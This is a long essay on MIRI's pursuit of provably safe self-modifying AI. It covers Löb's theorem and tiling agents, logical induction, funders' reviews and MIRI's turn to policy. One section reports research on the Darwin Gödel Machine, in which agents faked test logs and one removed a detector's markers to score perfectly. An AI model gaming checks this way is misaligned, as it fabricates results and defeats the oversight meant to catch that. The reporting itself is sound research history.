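Muehlhauser originally wrote that he could not find Yudkowsky using the phrase "provably friendly". A reader then sent him several passages, which he added to the essay in October 2014. The table lists them with other statements from the period.

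| Date | Writer | Wording | What the guarantee would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Yudkowsky | "provably correct rewrites" | Changes to the AI's own code |
| 2006 | Yudkowsky | "knowably stable in its goals" | The AI's goals after many changes |
| October 2008 | Yudkowsky | "provably correct Friendly AI" | He did not explain |
| December 2008 | Yudkowsky | "provably noncatastrophic self-modifications" | Changes to the AI's own code |
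| 2010 | Yudkowsky and colleagues | "strong guarantees about an agent's motivations" | What the AI tries to do, not what happens |
| 2010 | Goertzel | "provably Friendly architecture" | His summary of the Institute's view |

Yudkowsky hoped for a proof of safe self-modification. None of these passages promises a proof of good behaviour in the world, and the 2010 paper rules one out. But "provably correct Friendly AI" is so close to "provably Friendly AI" that critics understandably confused the two. Hoare's line about programming being an exact science had misled readers in much the same way.

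The argument resumed on LessWrong in 2014, when a critic observed that all of MIRI's published research seemed to be about formal proof, with nothing on testing, confinement, fail-safe mechanisms or the probability of failure. Someone replying for MIRI said that logic was a good language for toy models, which could give researchers a general idea of the problems of controlling an AGI, and that testing would require more knowledge of the eventual system than anyone had. The same person added that, as far as they could tell, MIRI had never claimed to be working on "provably Friendly AI".

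The critic suspected that MIRI was giving a new reason for exactly the same work on proofs after people had criticised its first one. He thought MIRI had originally argued that people could neither confine nor test a self-improving AI and so had to get it "provably right on the first try". The person replying for MIRI asked where anyone there had said that, and pointed out that nobody could write a formal specification that included the entire universe.

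Each of them was partly right. The critic produced no quotation to support "provably right on the first try", and the surviving texts don't contain one. But the emphasis had shifted between reasons for pursuing proof. From 2005 to 2010, Yudkowsky wrote about proofs that an AI would one day produce before changing its own code. By 2014, MIRI was mainly defending proof as a research tool, a much weaker claim that is much harder to refute. Yudkowsky had not given up the older reason, since in 2013 he still argued that self-modification must not carry a separate risk at each step.

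Much of the work at this time concerned an obstacle that Löb's theorem creates for a program that reasons about its own proofs. Yudkowsky wrote that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that working on this obstacle would bring anyone closer to a Friendly AI, but that "everything has to start somewhere". Researchers could check whether a proof worked, which they could not do with verbal arguments. Goertzel had asked for this kind of feedback in 2000, although he had also wanted people to build something.

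## Gödel machines and Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky hoped for an AI that would prove each change to its own code safe before making it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had already described a similar theoretical design, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The name honours Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical formula can refer to itself.

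### How a Gödel machine decides to rewrite itself

The machine takes inputs, such as readings from a robot's sensors, and produces outputs, such as commands to its motors. Its starting software consists of an ordinary problem solver, which does the job as well as its programmers could manage, and a proof searcher, which looks for better software. A utility function, u, gives the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life.

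The proof searcher starts from axioms about:

- how every instruction changes the computer's memory
- what each computation and action costs, and which inputs count as rewards
- whatever the programmers know about the environment
- the machine's complete starting code, including the proof searcher
- the utility function

It also has the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, since programmers can write programs that print their own code.

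The searcher tries out small programs that write proofs. Such a program can add an axiom, apply a rule of logic to earlier lines, or record what is currently in some part of the memory, but it has no way to add an invalid step. It can also propose a replacement for the machine's software. The search succeeds when the last line of a proof has this form, for some time t in the near future:

u(switch at time t) > u(don't switch at time t)

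The machine then waits until t and runs the replacement, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

"Don't switch" means continuing the search, so it includes the chance of finding something better. Suppose one replacement would bring a total reward of 110, but further searching would find one that brings 150. The inequality is false for the first replacement, so the machine can't prove it and keeps looking. Schmidhuber's theorem is that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that making it is better than waiting for an alternative.

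The search is extremely slow. It gives each proof-writing program time in proportion to its probability, which is lower for longer programs. In phase i, a program with probability p runs for 2ⁱ × p steps. If p is 1 in 1,024 and the program needs 1,000 steps, it finishes in phase 20, by which time the whole search has taken up to about two million steps, which is manageable. But if the programming language has 64 instructions, a program of 50 instructions has a probability of about 1 in 10⁹⁰, and the search could take 10⁹⁰ times as long as the program itself. Schmidhuber's proof that the search is as fast as the best proof-writing program up to a constant factor allows for a constant this large. The machine might later improve its own searcher, but it would have to find the first improvement with the original slow search.

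Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, but he did not think this was a great loss, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". Wei Dai's cipher example suggests otherwise, since cryptographers abandon a cipher that looks weak long before anyone proves it is weak.

The machine also evaluates every rewrite by its current utility function, whatever that is. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the greatest reward comes from pressing a lever repeatedly, and the machine finds a short proof that it should stop preparing and start pressing.

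Schmidhuber also suggested that the machine could easily prove the value of doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher, but this example raises a deeper problem. A faster searcher is worth having only if it is a good idea to act on the proofs it finds. If the axioms were inconsistent, the searcher could prove that a disastrous rewrite was useful, and a faster searcher would reach the disaster sooner. People who read the design assume that the axioms are sound, but the machine would have to prove this using those same axioms.

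### Löb's theorem and its proof

Let T be a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. T ⊢ P means that P has a proof in T. Proofs are strings of symbols, and strings can be coded as numbers, so a statement of arithmetic can also express that P has a proof in T. Logicians write this statement as □P, and T can be used to prove things about it.

If we trust T, we believe □P → P for every P: if P has a proof, P is true. It seems a modest thing for T to prove about itself. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it is far from modest:

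If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

In words, T can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only when it can prove P anyway.

If P is the statement 0 = 1, then □P → P means that T has no proof of 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it can also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

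The proof of Löb's theorem needs three facts about provability:

- (a) If T proves A, then T also proves □A, because checking a proof is a routine calculation.
- (b) T proves that if A → B and A both have proofs, then so does B.
- (c) T proves □A → □□A, which is fact (a) stated inside T.

It also uses Gödel's method of self-reference to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P", or □L → P. Now assume that T proves □P → P. The following reasoning can all be carried out in T:

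1. Suppose L has a proof. Since L is equivalent to □L → P, that statement has a proof too, by (a) and (b).
2. By (c), □L also has a proof. Combining the two proofs as in (b) gives a proof of P. So □L → □P.
3. We assumed □P → P. Together with step 2, this gives □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so we have just proved L.
5. By (a), we now have □L, and step 3 gives P.

The argument never uses anything about what P means. It works just as well if P is "this rewrite is safe".

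### Why an agent cannot approve its own twin

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in a formal system T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.

1. Agent 2 will take an action b only if it finds a proof in T that b is safe.
2. Agent 2 will be faster or better informed, so agent 1 cannot predict which actions it will take. Agent 1 knows only that each of them will have such a proof.
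3. Before building agent 2, agent 1 has to prove in T that whatever agent 2 does will be safe.
4. For this it needs "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe", for every action b that agent 2 might take.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves this about b only if it already proves that b is safe. If b is in fact dangerous, a sound system can't do that.
6. So agent 1 cannot approve agent 2 by this general argument, even though agent 2 follows exactly the same rule as agent 1.

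For example, imagine a water tank with one valve. The only possible action is to open the valve, and P is the statement that opening it will not cause a flood. Agent 1 has an hour to decide and hasn't proved P. Agent 2 would have a year, and would open the valve if it found a proof of P in T. Otherwise it would leave the valve shut, which agent 1 knows is safe.

If agent 2 leaves the valve shut, there is no flood. If agent 2 opens it, then P has a proof in T, but agent 1 must still infer P from the fact that P has a proof. Proving that agent 2 is safe therefore means proving □P → P. By Löb's theorem, agent 1 can do this only if T proves P. The theorem's proof also shows how to turn a proof of □P → P into a proof of P by adding a few lines. So agent 1 can approve agent 2 only when it could open the valve itself, which makes handing over the decision unnecessary.

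Since agent 2 has only a year, agent 1 could in principle check every proof agent 2 might find in that time, but this would take far more work than the job it wanted to hand over.

### Ways around the obstacle

In June 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff released a 20,000-word draft on this problem, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the second in a series called Open Problems in Friendly AI. They had refined it at two MIRI workshops, the first with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano. They called agents "tiling" if each approves a very similar successor with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They named the problem the Löbian obstacle. They and others found several partial solutions.

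The simplest approach is to give each successor a weaker proof system. T₀ is ordinary arithmetic, and T₁ is T₀ with an added axiom for each statement P: if T₀ proves P, then P is true. T₂ has the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. Löb's theorem does not apply, because no system has such axioms about itself. In the valve example, agent 1 can use T₁ and approve an agent 2 that uses T₀.

But every handover uses up one level. An agent that starts with T₁₀,₀₀₀ can have a line of 10,000 successors, and the last cannot approve another in this way. The later agents, which are supposed to be the most capable, accept the fewest proofs. An AI that had to make a million changes would need to start with at least a million levels, and somebody would have to choose the number in advance.

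Herreshoff found an endless sequence of systems, known as the waterfall, in which each system supports reasoning about the next. But agents that use it can put off a task forever. Suppose their goal is for one of them to press a button someday. Agent 1 proves that agent 2 will act only if somebody is going to press it, so agent 1 can leave the job to agent 2. Agent 2 leaves it to agent 3 for the same reason, and so on. Nobody ever presses the button, even though each agent has a proof that somebody will.

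Another method, parametric polymorphism, adds a whole number κ to the system without giving it a value. When an agent uses one of its successor's theorems, it must replace κ with κ − 1. Suppose each agent acts only on a proof that nothing will go wrong for the next κ steps. Agent 1 can check directly that the first step, building agent 2, is harmless. Agent 2 will act only on a proof that its next κ steps are safe, which agent 1 may count as κ − 1 safe steps. Adding the first step gives agent 1 the κ safe steps it needs. Agent 2 can approve agent 3 in the same way, using the same system, so the sequence of successors can continue indefinitely.

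This trick works only for goals that divide into steps. "Never cause a flood" is such a goal because it means no flood at step 1, none at step 2, and so on. The trick fails for "build a bridge eventually", since no number of steps without a mishap guarantees a bridge. According to a comment in *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a LessWrong discussion from 2014, the agents known to tile were satisficers, which accept any plan that is good enough, and "meliorizers", which try to improve on a fallback plan. Agents that look for the best possible plan were not yet known to tile. An attempt to extend the method with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers into the infinite, contained a mistake, as its author acknowledged.

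Probabilistic reflection, which Christiano worked out with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász, replaces proof with degrees of belief. The system gives every statement a probability, including statements about its own probabilities. If it had exact access to those probabilities, it would run into a contradiction with the statement L, "the system gives L a probability below one half". If it gave L less than one half, L would be true and the system would have to give it 1. If it gave L one half or more, L would be false and the system would have to give it 0. Christiano and colleagues avoided the contradiction by giving the system access to its probabilities to any desired precision but never exactly. The system gives L a probability of exactly one half, but can't determine whether the value is one half or very slightly less.

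Unlike an ordinary proof system, a system like this can have confidence in its own reasoning, up to a tiny error. However, no computer can calculate the probabilities. Christiano and colleagues proved that suitable probabilities exist but gave no way to find them. MIRI's later work on logical induction produced probabilities that a computer can calculate, though very slowly.

Researchers have continued to pursue the probabilistic approach. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he did not show that such agents tile. Demski and colleagues sketch some results for agents that maximise expected utility using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before seeing any evidence.

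Yudkowsky wanted to remove compounding risks, but giving up certainty brings them back only if the agents keep inventing new ways of reasoning, each of which might be unsound. If the agents all keep the same methods, they share a single risk that those methods are unsound, and it does not compound.

### Whether the obstacle mattered in practice

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had published on verification, doubted that real systems would meet this obstacle. In a LessWrong discussion, he pointed out that people routinely prove facts about programs, even though no method can settle every question about every program. He added that people predict their own future behaviour reasonably well, and that he had seen no argument that this would be harder for AIs.

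Steinhardt argued that an AI can choose replacements for its code that are easy to analyse. One standard technique divides all possible states of the world into a few groups. For the water tank, the groups might be low, medium, high and overflowing. An arrow runs from one group to another if the new code could take any state in the first to any state in the second. If no path of arrows leads from "low" to "overflowing", the new code cannot cause a flood when the tank starts low. The method never accepts a dangerous program as long as the model of the tank is right. It may reject some safe programs, because it draws too many arrows, but the AI only has to choose a program that passes.

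Another commenter asked whether a safety module that vetoes an AI's dangerous plans would have to block a change as small as replacing a slow sorting method with a faster one. It would not, because proving that both methods always return the same list is ordinary program verification and doesn't involve Löb's theorem. The obstacle arises when an AI replaces the part of itself that decides which proofs to act on and can't examine the new part's decisions one by one.

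A researcher who replied on MIRI's behalf agreed that undecidability was not the problem. He thought the problem was that today's verification tools examine the details of a particular program, such as by showing that a counter falls on every pass through a loop. The first version of an AI could not examine the millionth version this way, because the millionth would use design principles that the first did not understand. It would need a general argument that each version builds only safe versions, so every later version is safe. The researcher pointed out that Steinhardt used such reasoning himself when he assumed that an AI would be safe if it accepted only changes with proofs. An AI that relies on the proof system alone can't reason this way, whereas people can because they believe that whatever the system proves is true.

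The two men also disagreed about how reliable an AI could be without proofs. The researcher imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tried to become superintelligent through billions of small changes. He thought that if the emulation relied on ordinary careful reasoning, it would either lose its values or stop early because it could not be confident enough. Steinhardt broadly agreed that he expected some other kind of reasoning to work, closer to human thought than to formal logic but reliable enough for the job. Neither could describe such reasoning in detail.

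Steinhardt's main complaint was that MIRI had no concrete examples, and that the argument looked "really fishy" as soon as he tried to think of one. The researcher admitted that he could not write down a real-world AI that ran into the obstacle, because he could not write down any general AI, and that he could offer only simple mathematical models. The lack of examples seriously weakens the case for working on the obstacle, but it does not refute the argument about the millionth version. Steinhardt's method works for changes that an AI can analyse directly, and nobody knew whether a self-improving AI could manage with only those changes.

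MIRI's side defended the work in two ways that do not fit together well. The researcher forecast that a Friendly AI would probably use something very much like formal proofs for most of its rewrites. Yudkowsky and Christiano treated the obstacle as a starting point for understanding the problem. Christiano wrote that he did not want to prove things about real AI algorithms and was happy to form justified beliefs about them by any method. He was interested because nobody had a formal account of reasoning such as "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". He called his own results plausibly, but not obviously, a significant contribution. The second defence is that proof is a research tool, so it holds even if no AI ever uses formal proofs.

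### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proofs with tests. They argued that, in practice, nobody can prove whether most changes to an AI system will help. For instance, a new testing tool might suit one setup but confuse the agent in another.

Their machine is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code that lets it edit files and run commands. It can rewrite the Python code but not the language model. It starts with a single agent in an archive and repeats these steps:

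1. It chooses a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code it attempts 50 more, and if it is among the best so far another 140. (These numbers are for the SWE-bench test.)
4. Any new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

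Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to rewrite the code. The two tests were SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
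| SWE-bench, after swapping in Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, after swapping in o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The last three rows matter most because they show that the changes also helped with models and tasks not used in the search. A human programmer might have thought of many of the changes. The agents learned to replace a few lines instead of rewriting a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

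Two simpler versions did worse. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to the agents never improved the process of changing them. The other kept only the latest working agent, so one bad change could hold back everything after it. The archive avoids this problem. On SWE-bench, the line of agents leading to the best one included two changes that lowered the score, at rounds 4 and 56. Schmidhuber's machine would have made those changes only if it could prove that they would help later.

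These tests can detect a large improvement in programming ability, but they are much too small to rule out rare disasters. If an agent completed 200 tasks without doing anything dangerous, we could be 95 per cent confident only that its rate of dangerous behaviour was below about 1.5 per cent. Yudkowsky's argument requires a rate thousands of times lower for 10,000 changes. For safety, Zhang and colleagues relied on isolated environments, time limits and a record of every change, rather than on the benchmarks. The agents also could not alter the procedure that chose parents and managed the archive.

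### A perfect score for removing the detector

The agents sometimes made up their test results. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which developed the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia, describes an agent that wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests the agent had never run. The log became part of the text the agent was working from, so it went on as if the tests had taken place.

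The researchers tried to get the machine to fix this problem itself. They inserted markers whenever an agent really used a tool, so markers in the language model's own text meant that it was imitating tool use. On each of three tasks, an agent could score up to 1 for avoiding such imitations, and up to 2 if it also used tools every time it called the model. The researchers hid the scoring code because they had found that agents cheated more often when the code was visible to them.

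In 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting invented tool results from its output. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the markers the detector relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector missed the invented results that remained. Sakana AI reports that the researchers caught this easily because they could trace every change, but it also wants ways to prevent such cheating.

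A proof requirement would not have prevented this. If a real Gödel machine's utility function were the detector's score, the machine could correctly prove that removing the markers would raise the score, and would then remove them. The specification was at fault because it measured marks in a log, while the researchers cared about whether the agent had used its tools.

Later systems have opened more of the process to change. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on an agent and all its descendants. This is a rough substitute for what Schmidhuber's inequality required, since the value of a rewrite includes the later rewrites it leads to. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system that can also edit its own self-modification procedure. Löb's theorem makes this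 kind of change especially hard to justify by proof. Hyperagents avoids that obstacle because it can adopt changes without proof, but a bad change to the procedure can affect every later change.

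## How MIRI moved away from its mathematical programme

MIRI made mathematical research its main work in 2013. A decade later, it was mainly trying to persuade governments to stop companies from building AI much more capable than people. At each step in between, its leaders, critics and largest funder gave their reasons in public.

### Karnofsky's objections

Holden Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend Yudkowsky's institute.

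Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built a superintelligent AI, had a formal argument that its goals were friendly, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check the argument. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute then switched the AI on. The proof might be wrong, as Wei Dai had warned proofs in cryptography often are. The programmers might have formalised their values badly, or formalised them well without noticing that those values led to disaster. The AI's model of the world might have a flaw that appeared only after the AI had changed the world a great deal. Underlying these concerns was his general belief that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

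Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90 per cent. The objection is to a proof of good behaviour. It is weaker against a proof that an AI keeps its goals, although most of the dangers on his list would remain after such a proof.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. A "tool" AI would calculate the best action and report it, whereas an "agent" would carry it out. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it displays a good route and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky expected very capable AI to be a tool by default, because almost all software was. This forecast now looks wrong. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that the first chatbots answered a prompt and stopped, but their successors browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects.

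Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, replied that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered in clear writing.

### Tests and a change of context

In 2013 Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of Anthropic) met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to argue about MIRI's plans. The transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Karnofsky became executive director of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell.

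Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky did not trust any statistical guarantee. Yudkowsky replied that he did trust them, but only for the cases they covered. If 1,000 independent draws from a barrel all succeed, the next draw from the same barrel has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of failing. But an AI that has just become superintelligent is in a situation no test has sampled, so its behaviour is a draw from a different barrel. Yudkowsky said he would happily accept a 99.999 per cent guarantee, but he didn't believe that statistical testing could reach even 90 per cent.

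Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system that had learned from data and that nobody understood in detail. Yudkowsky was mostly comfortable with that, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the system only formed beliefs about the world. He wanted rigour in the parts of the AI that choose actions, above all those that change its own code.

Muehlhauser compared the job to sending a robot to Mars, for which engineers test some parts statistically, prove properties of others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt objected that Mars is an unusually easy environment because it contains so little.

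Muehlhauser also said that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". So MIRI was aware of machine learning when it chose mathematics. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make such a system safe after it was built, and he wanted a theory for people who would design for safety from the start.

### The 2014 agenda

In 2014 Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein set out MIRI's initial technical programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argued that when mistakes could be catastrophic, engineers need a precise statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and a precise explanation of why that particular system solves it, not just extensive testing and a feeling that it will keep working. The explanation has to wait until there is a system to study, but researchers could start on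 the problem statement immediately.

Soares, who became MIRI's executive director, named five open problems:

- how to reason well about mathematical claims that nobody has proved or disproved
- how to identify the best available action, given a model of the world and a goal
- how to learn about a world that contains the learner
- how to connect a goal to the things it refers to in a realistic model of the world
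- how to reason about the behaviour of smarter reasoners, which is where the Löbian obstacle comes in

MIRI used proofs in this work to identify and discard flawed proposals. Answering questions online in October 2016, its staff wrote that they did not generally think in terms of "proving the friendliness" of an AI. They thought the main difficulty was working out what properties a safe system should have. They often assumed unlimited computing power to study how to solve a problem in principle.

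In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) cites Yudkowsky's comparison of AI alignment work to trying to land on the Moon before anyone has discovered Newtonian mechanics. The comparison depends on the theory fitting whatever people build. Newton's laws apply to every rocket, but a theory of ideal reasoners may not help engineers much in understanding a trained neural network.

### Logical induction

MIRI's strongest result concerns the first problem on Soares's list. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, and a statement cannot be less probable than one that implies it. An ideal reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, whereas a person who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give 7 a probability of 10 per cent.

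*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a logical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 per cent. Each day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, the market sets new prices, and programs called traders buy and sell at those prices. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

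A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. "Possible" means consistent with what the theorem prover has established so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has bought nine shares before then and can lose at most $4.50. From day 10, every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader's gain reaches $500 by day 1,000 and keeps growing.

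A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can calculate such prices, using this procedure:

1. List all efficient traders. Each day, combine the ones reached so far into one large trader, giving each a limited budget and giving less weight to those further down the list.
2. Find prices at which the combined trader can make almost no money, whatever turns out to be true.
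3. Publish those prices and repeat the next day.

If any one trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, and step 2 prevents that.

Step 2 needs a rule that traders' orders change continuously with prices. Without it, the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" would bring back the paradox that Christiano and colleagues had faced. A trader could buy the sentence below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, so no price would balance the market. Under the rule, the trader must shift gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, so at some price it does neither.

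Many good properties follow from the definition by the same kind of argument, because any pattern that an efficient program can spot is a way to make money until the prices reflect it:

- Prices settle down. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader holding at most one share could buy low, sell high and make 20 cents each time.
- Prices run ahead of proof. If an efficient program generates an endless list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proofs take far longer to find.
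- If no efficient program can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.
- A logical inductor learns to trust its later probabilities more than its present ones. This is a probabilistic relative of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for agents relying on proof.

The algorithm is far too slow to use on a real problem, and no one can direct it to a particular question such as Goldbach's conjecture or know how long to wait. Suppose someone could calculate, for any sentence and any price below $1, a deadline after which the sentence's price must be higher than that if the sentence has a proof. We could then search for a proof and for a missed deadline at the same time. One search would have to succeed, because the price of a sentence without a proof settles below $1. We could therefore find out whether any given sentence has a proof, and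 logicians have shown that no program can do this for all of arithmetic.

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". They compared the inductors with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out, although its idea of combining many weighted experts is now common in machine learning. Soares likewise wrote that machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction and weren't supposed to. He was excited because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of sensible probabilities for mathematical claims.

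Other theorists have taken up logical induction. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of choice for agents that cannot work out every consequence of what they know. Levine suggests using logical induction for a program that can read another program's code but has not yet proved whether that other program will cooperate. These are good results for proof as a research tool, but they are still theoretical and not linked to any particular AI system.

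### Open Philanthropy's reviews and grants

In 2016 Open Philanthropy assessed the quality of MIRI's work. MIRI supplied five results from the previous 18 months, four about uncertainty in mathematics and one about programs that reason about computations like their own. Four technical advisers, Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, divided the four written papers so that two advisers read each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda, and the advisers and staff then met for a day.

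The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The clear exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on a proof assistant that reasons about its own logic. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also doubted that solving the agenda's problems was crucial to safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if AI transformed the world within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

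The review had weaknesses. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation. The selection favoured newer staff. Steinhardt and Amodei had argued against MIRI's approach in 2013, although Christiano had worked with MIRI and was the most optimistic of the four. The reviewers were unimpressed, as MIRI had predicted they probably would be whether or not it had made progress. Because of that prediction, MIRI would not count a bad review as evidence against its work.

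Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, which MIRI said was its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made a grant despite its doubts because few people were qualified to judge the research, and because MIRI had described early on, and in detail, the problem of giving an AI the right goals. The grant was also partly a thank-you for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

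A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main reason, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher who cared about AI safety. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical. One expert's enthusiasm is weak evidence that the research would make AI safer, and Open Philanthropy claimed only that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable.

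### Research that MIRI did not publish

In 2018 Soares announced that MIRI had begun new research the year before, aiming to replace gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their numbers to reduce error. MIRI wanted a method that was just as broadly applicable but easier to understand and direct. The researchers wrote software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their intuitions. Soares called the purpose "deconfusion", which meant being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense.

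Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most new results private by default. Explaining half-formed ideas took time, and researchers said they thought more freely when they didn't expect to publish. The results might also help other people build dangerous AI sooner. Soares couldn't tell in advance whether a MIRI discovery would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which calculates upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, while probability theory was central to the invention of modern machine learning.

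Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism. MIRI also gave up the outside readers whom De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had thought essential. For example, Soares reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling agents problem before the paper was out, and said it would appear soon, or at least eventually.

The new work did not last long. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI stopped partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive.

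This verdict applied only to the 2017 project, and the older mathematical work continued alongside it. That year Scott Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for cases where all of the learner's hypotheses may be false.

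### From research to a campaign for a halt

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, an essay on why he expected AI to kill everyone. He wrote that he would settle for an AGI that could do something decisive to protect the world with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and that he was not asking for "provable" alignment. In 2013 he had talked about raising a 90 per cent guarantee to 99.99999 per cent. He thought nobody knew how to meet even the lower standard.

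In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI now put policy first, public communication second and research third. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and Bourgon thought governments had become more open to the idea since the release of ChatGPT.

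This was a big change for Yudkowsky, who in 2021 had doubted that public fear of AI would achieve much and had asked what a two-year delay would be for if everyone died anyway. In September 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for a worldwide halt. MIRI has since used its website to promote a documentary, *The AI Doc*. Levine reports that by September 2026 a member of the British House of Commons had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and another was planned in the US Congress. Many others had also campaigned for such laws, so it is hard to say how much MIRI contributed.

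### Stalled mathematics, deep learning or too little time

The evidence that the mathematics stalled is mixed. Open Philanthropy found limited progress in 2016, but MIRI published logical induction in full only after that review, and Soares counted it as serious progress on two or perhaps three of his five problems. By 2020, the public work that MIRI found most interesting was new frameworks for stating problems rather than solutions to them. The project that "largely failed" was mostly unpublished software, so outsiders can infer little about the theorems from its failure. It seems that the mathematics advanced slowly rather than stalled, and that nobody got from a theorem to a design for a safe AI.

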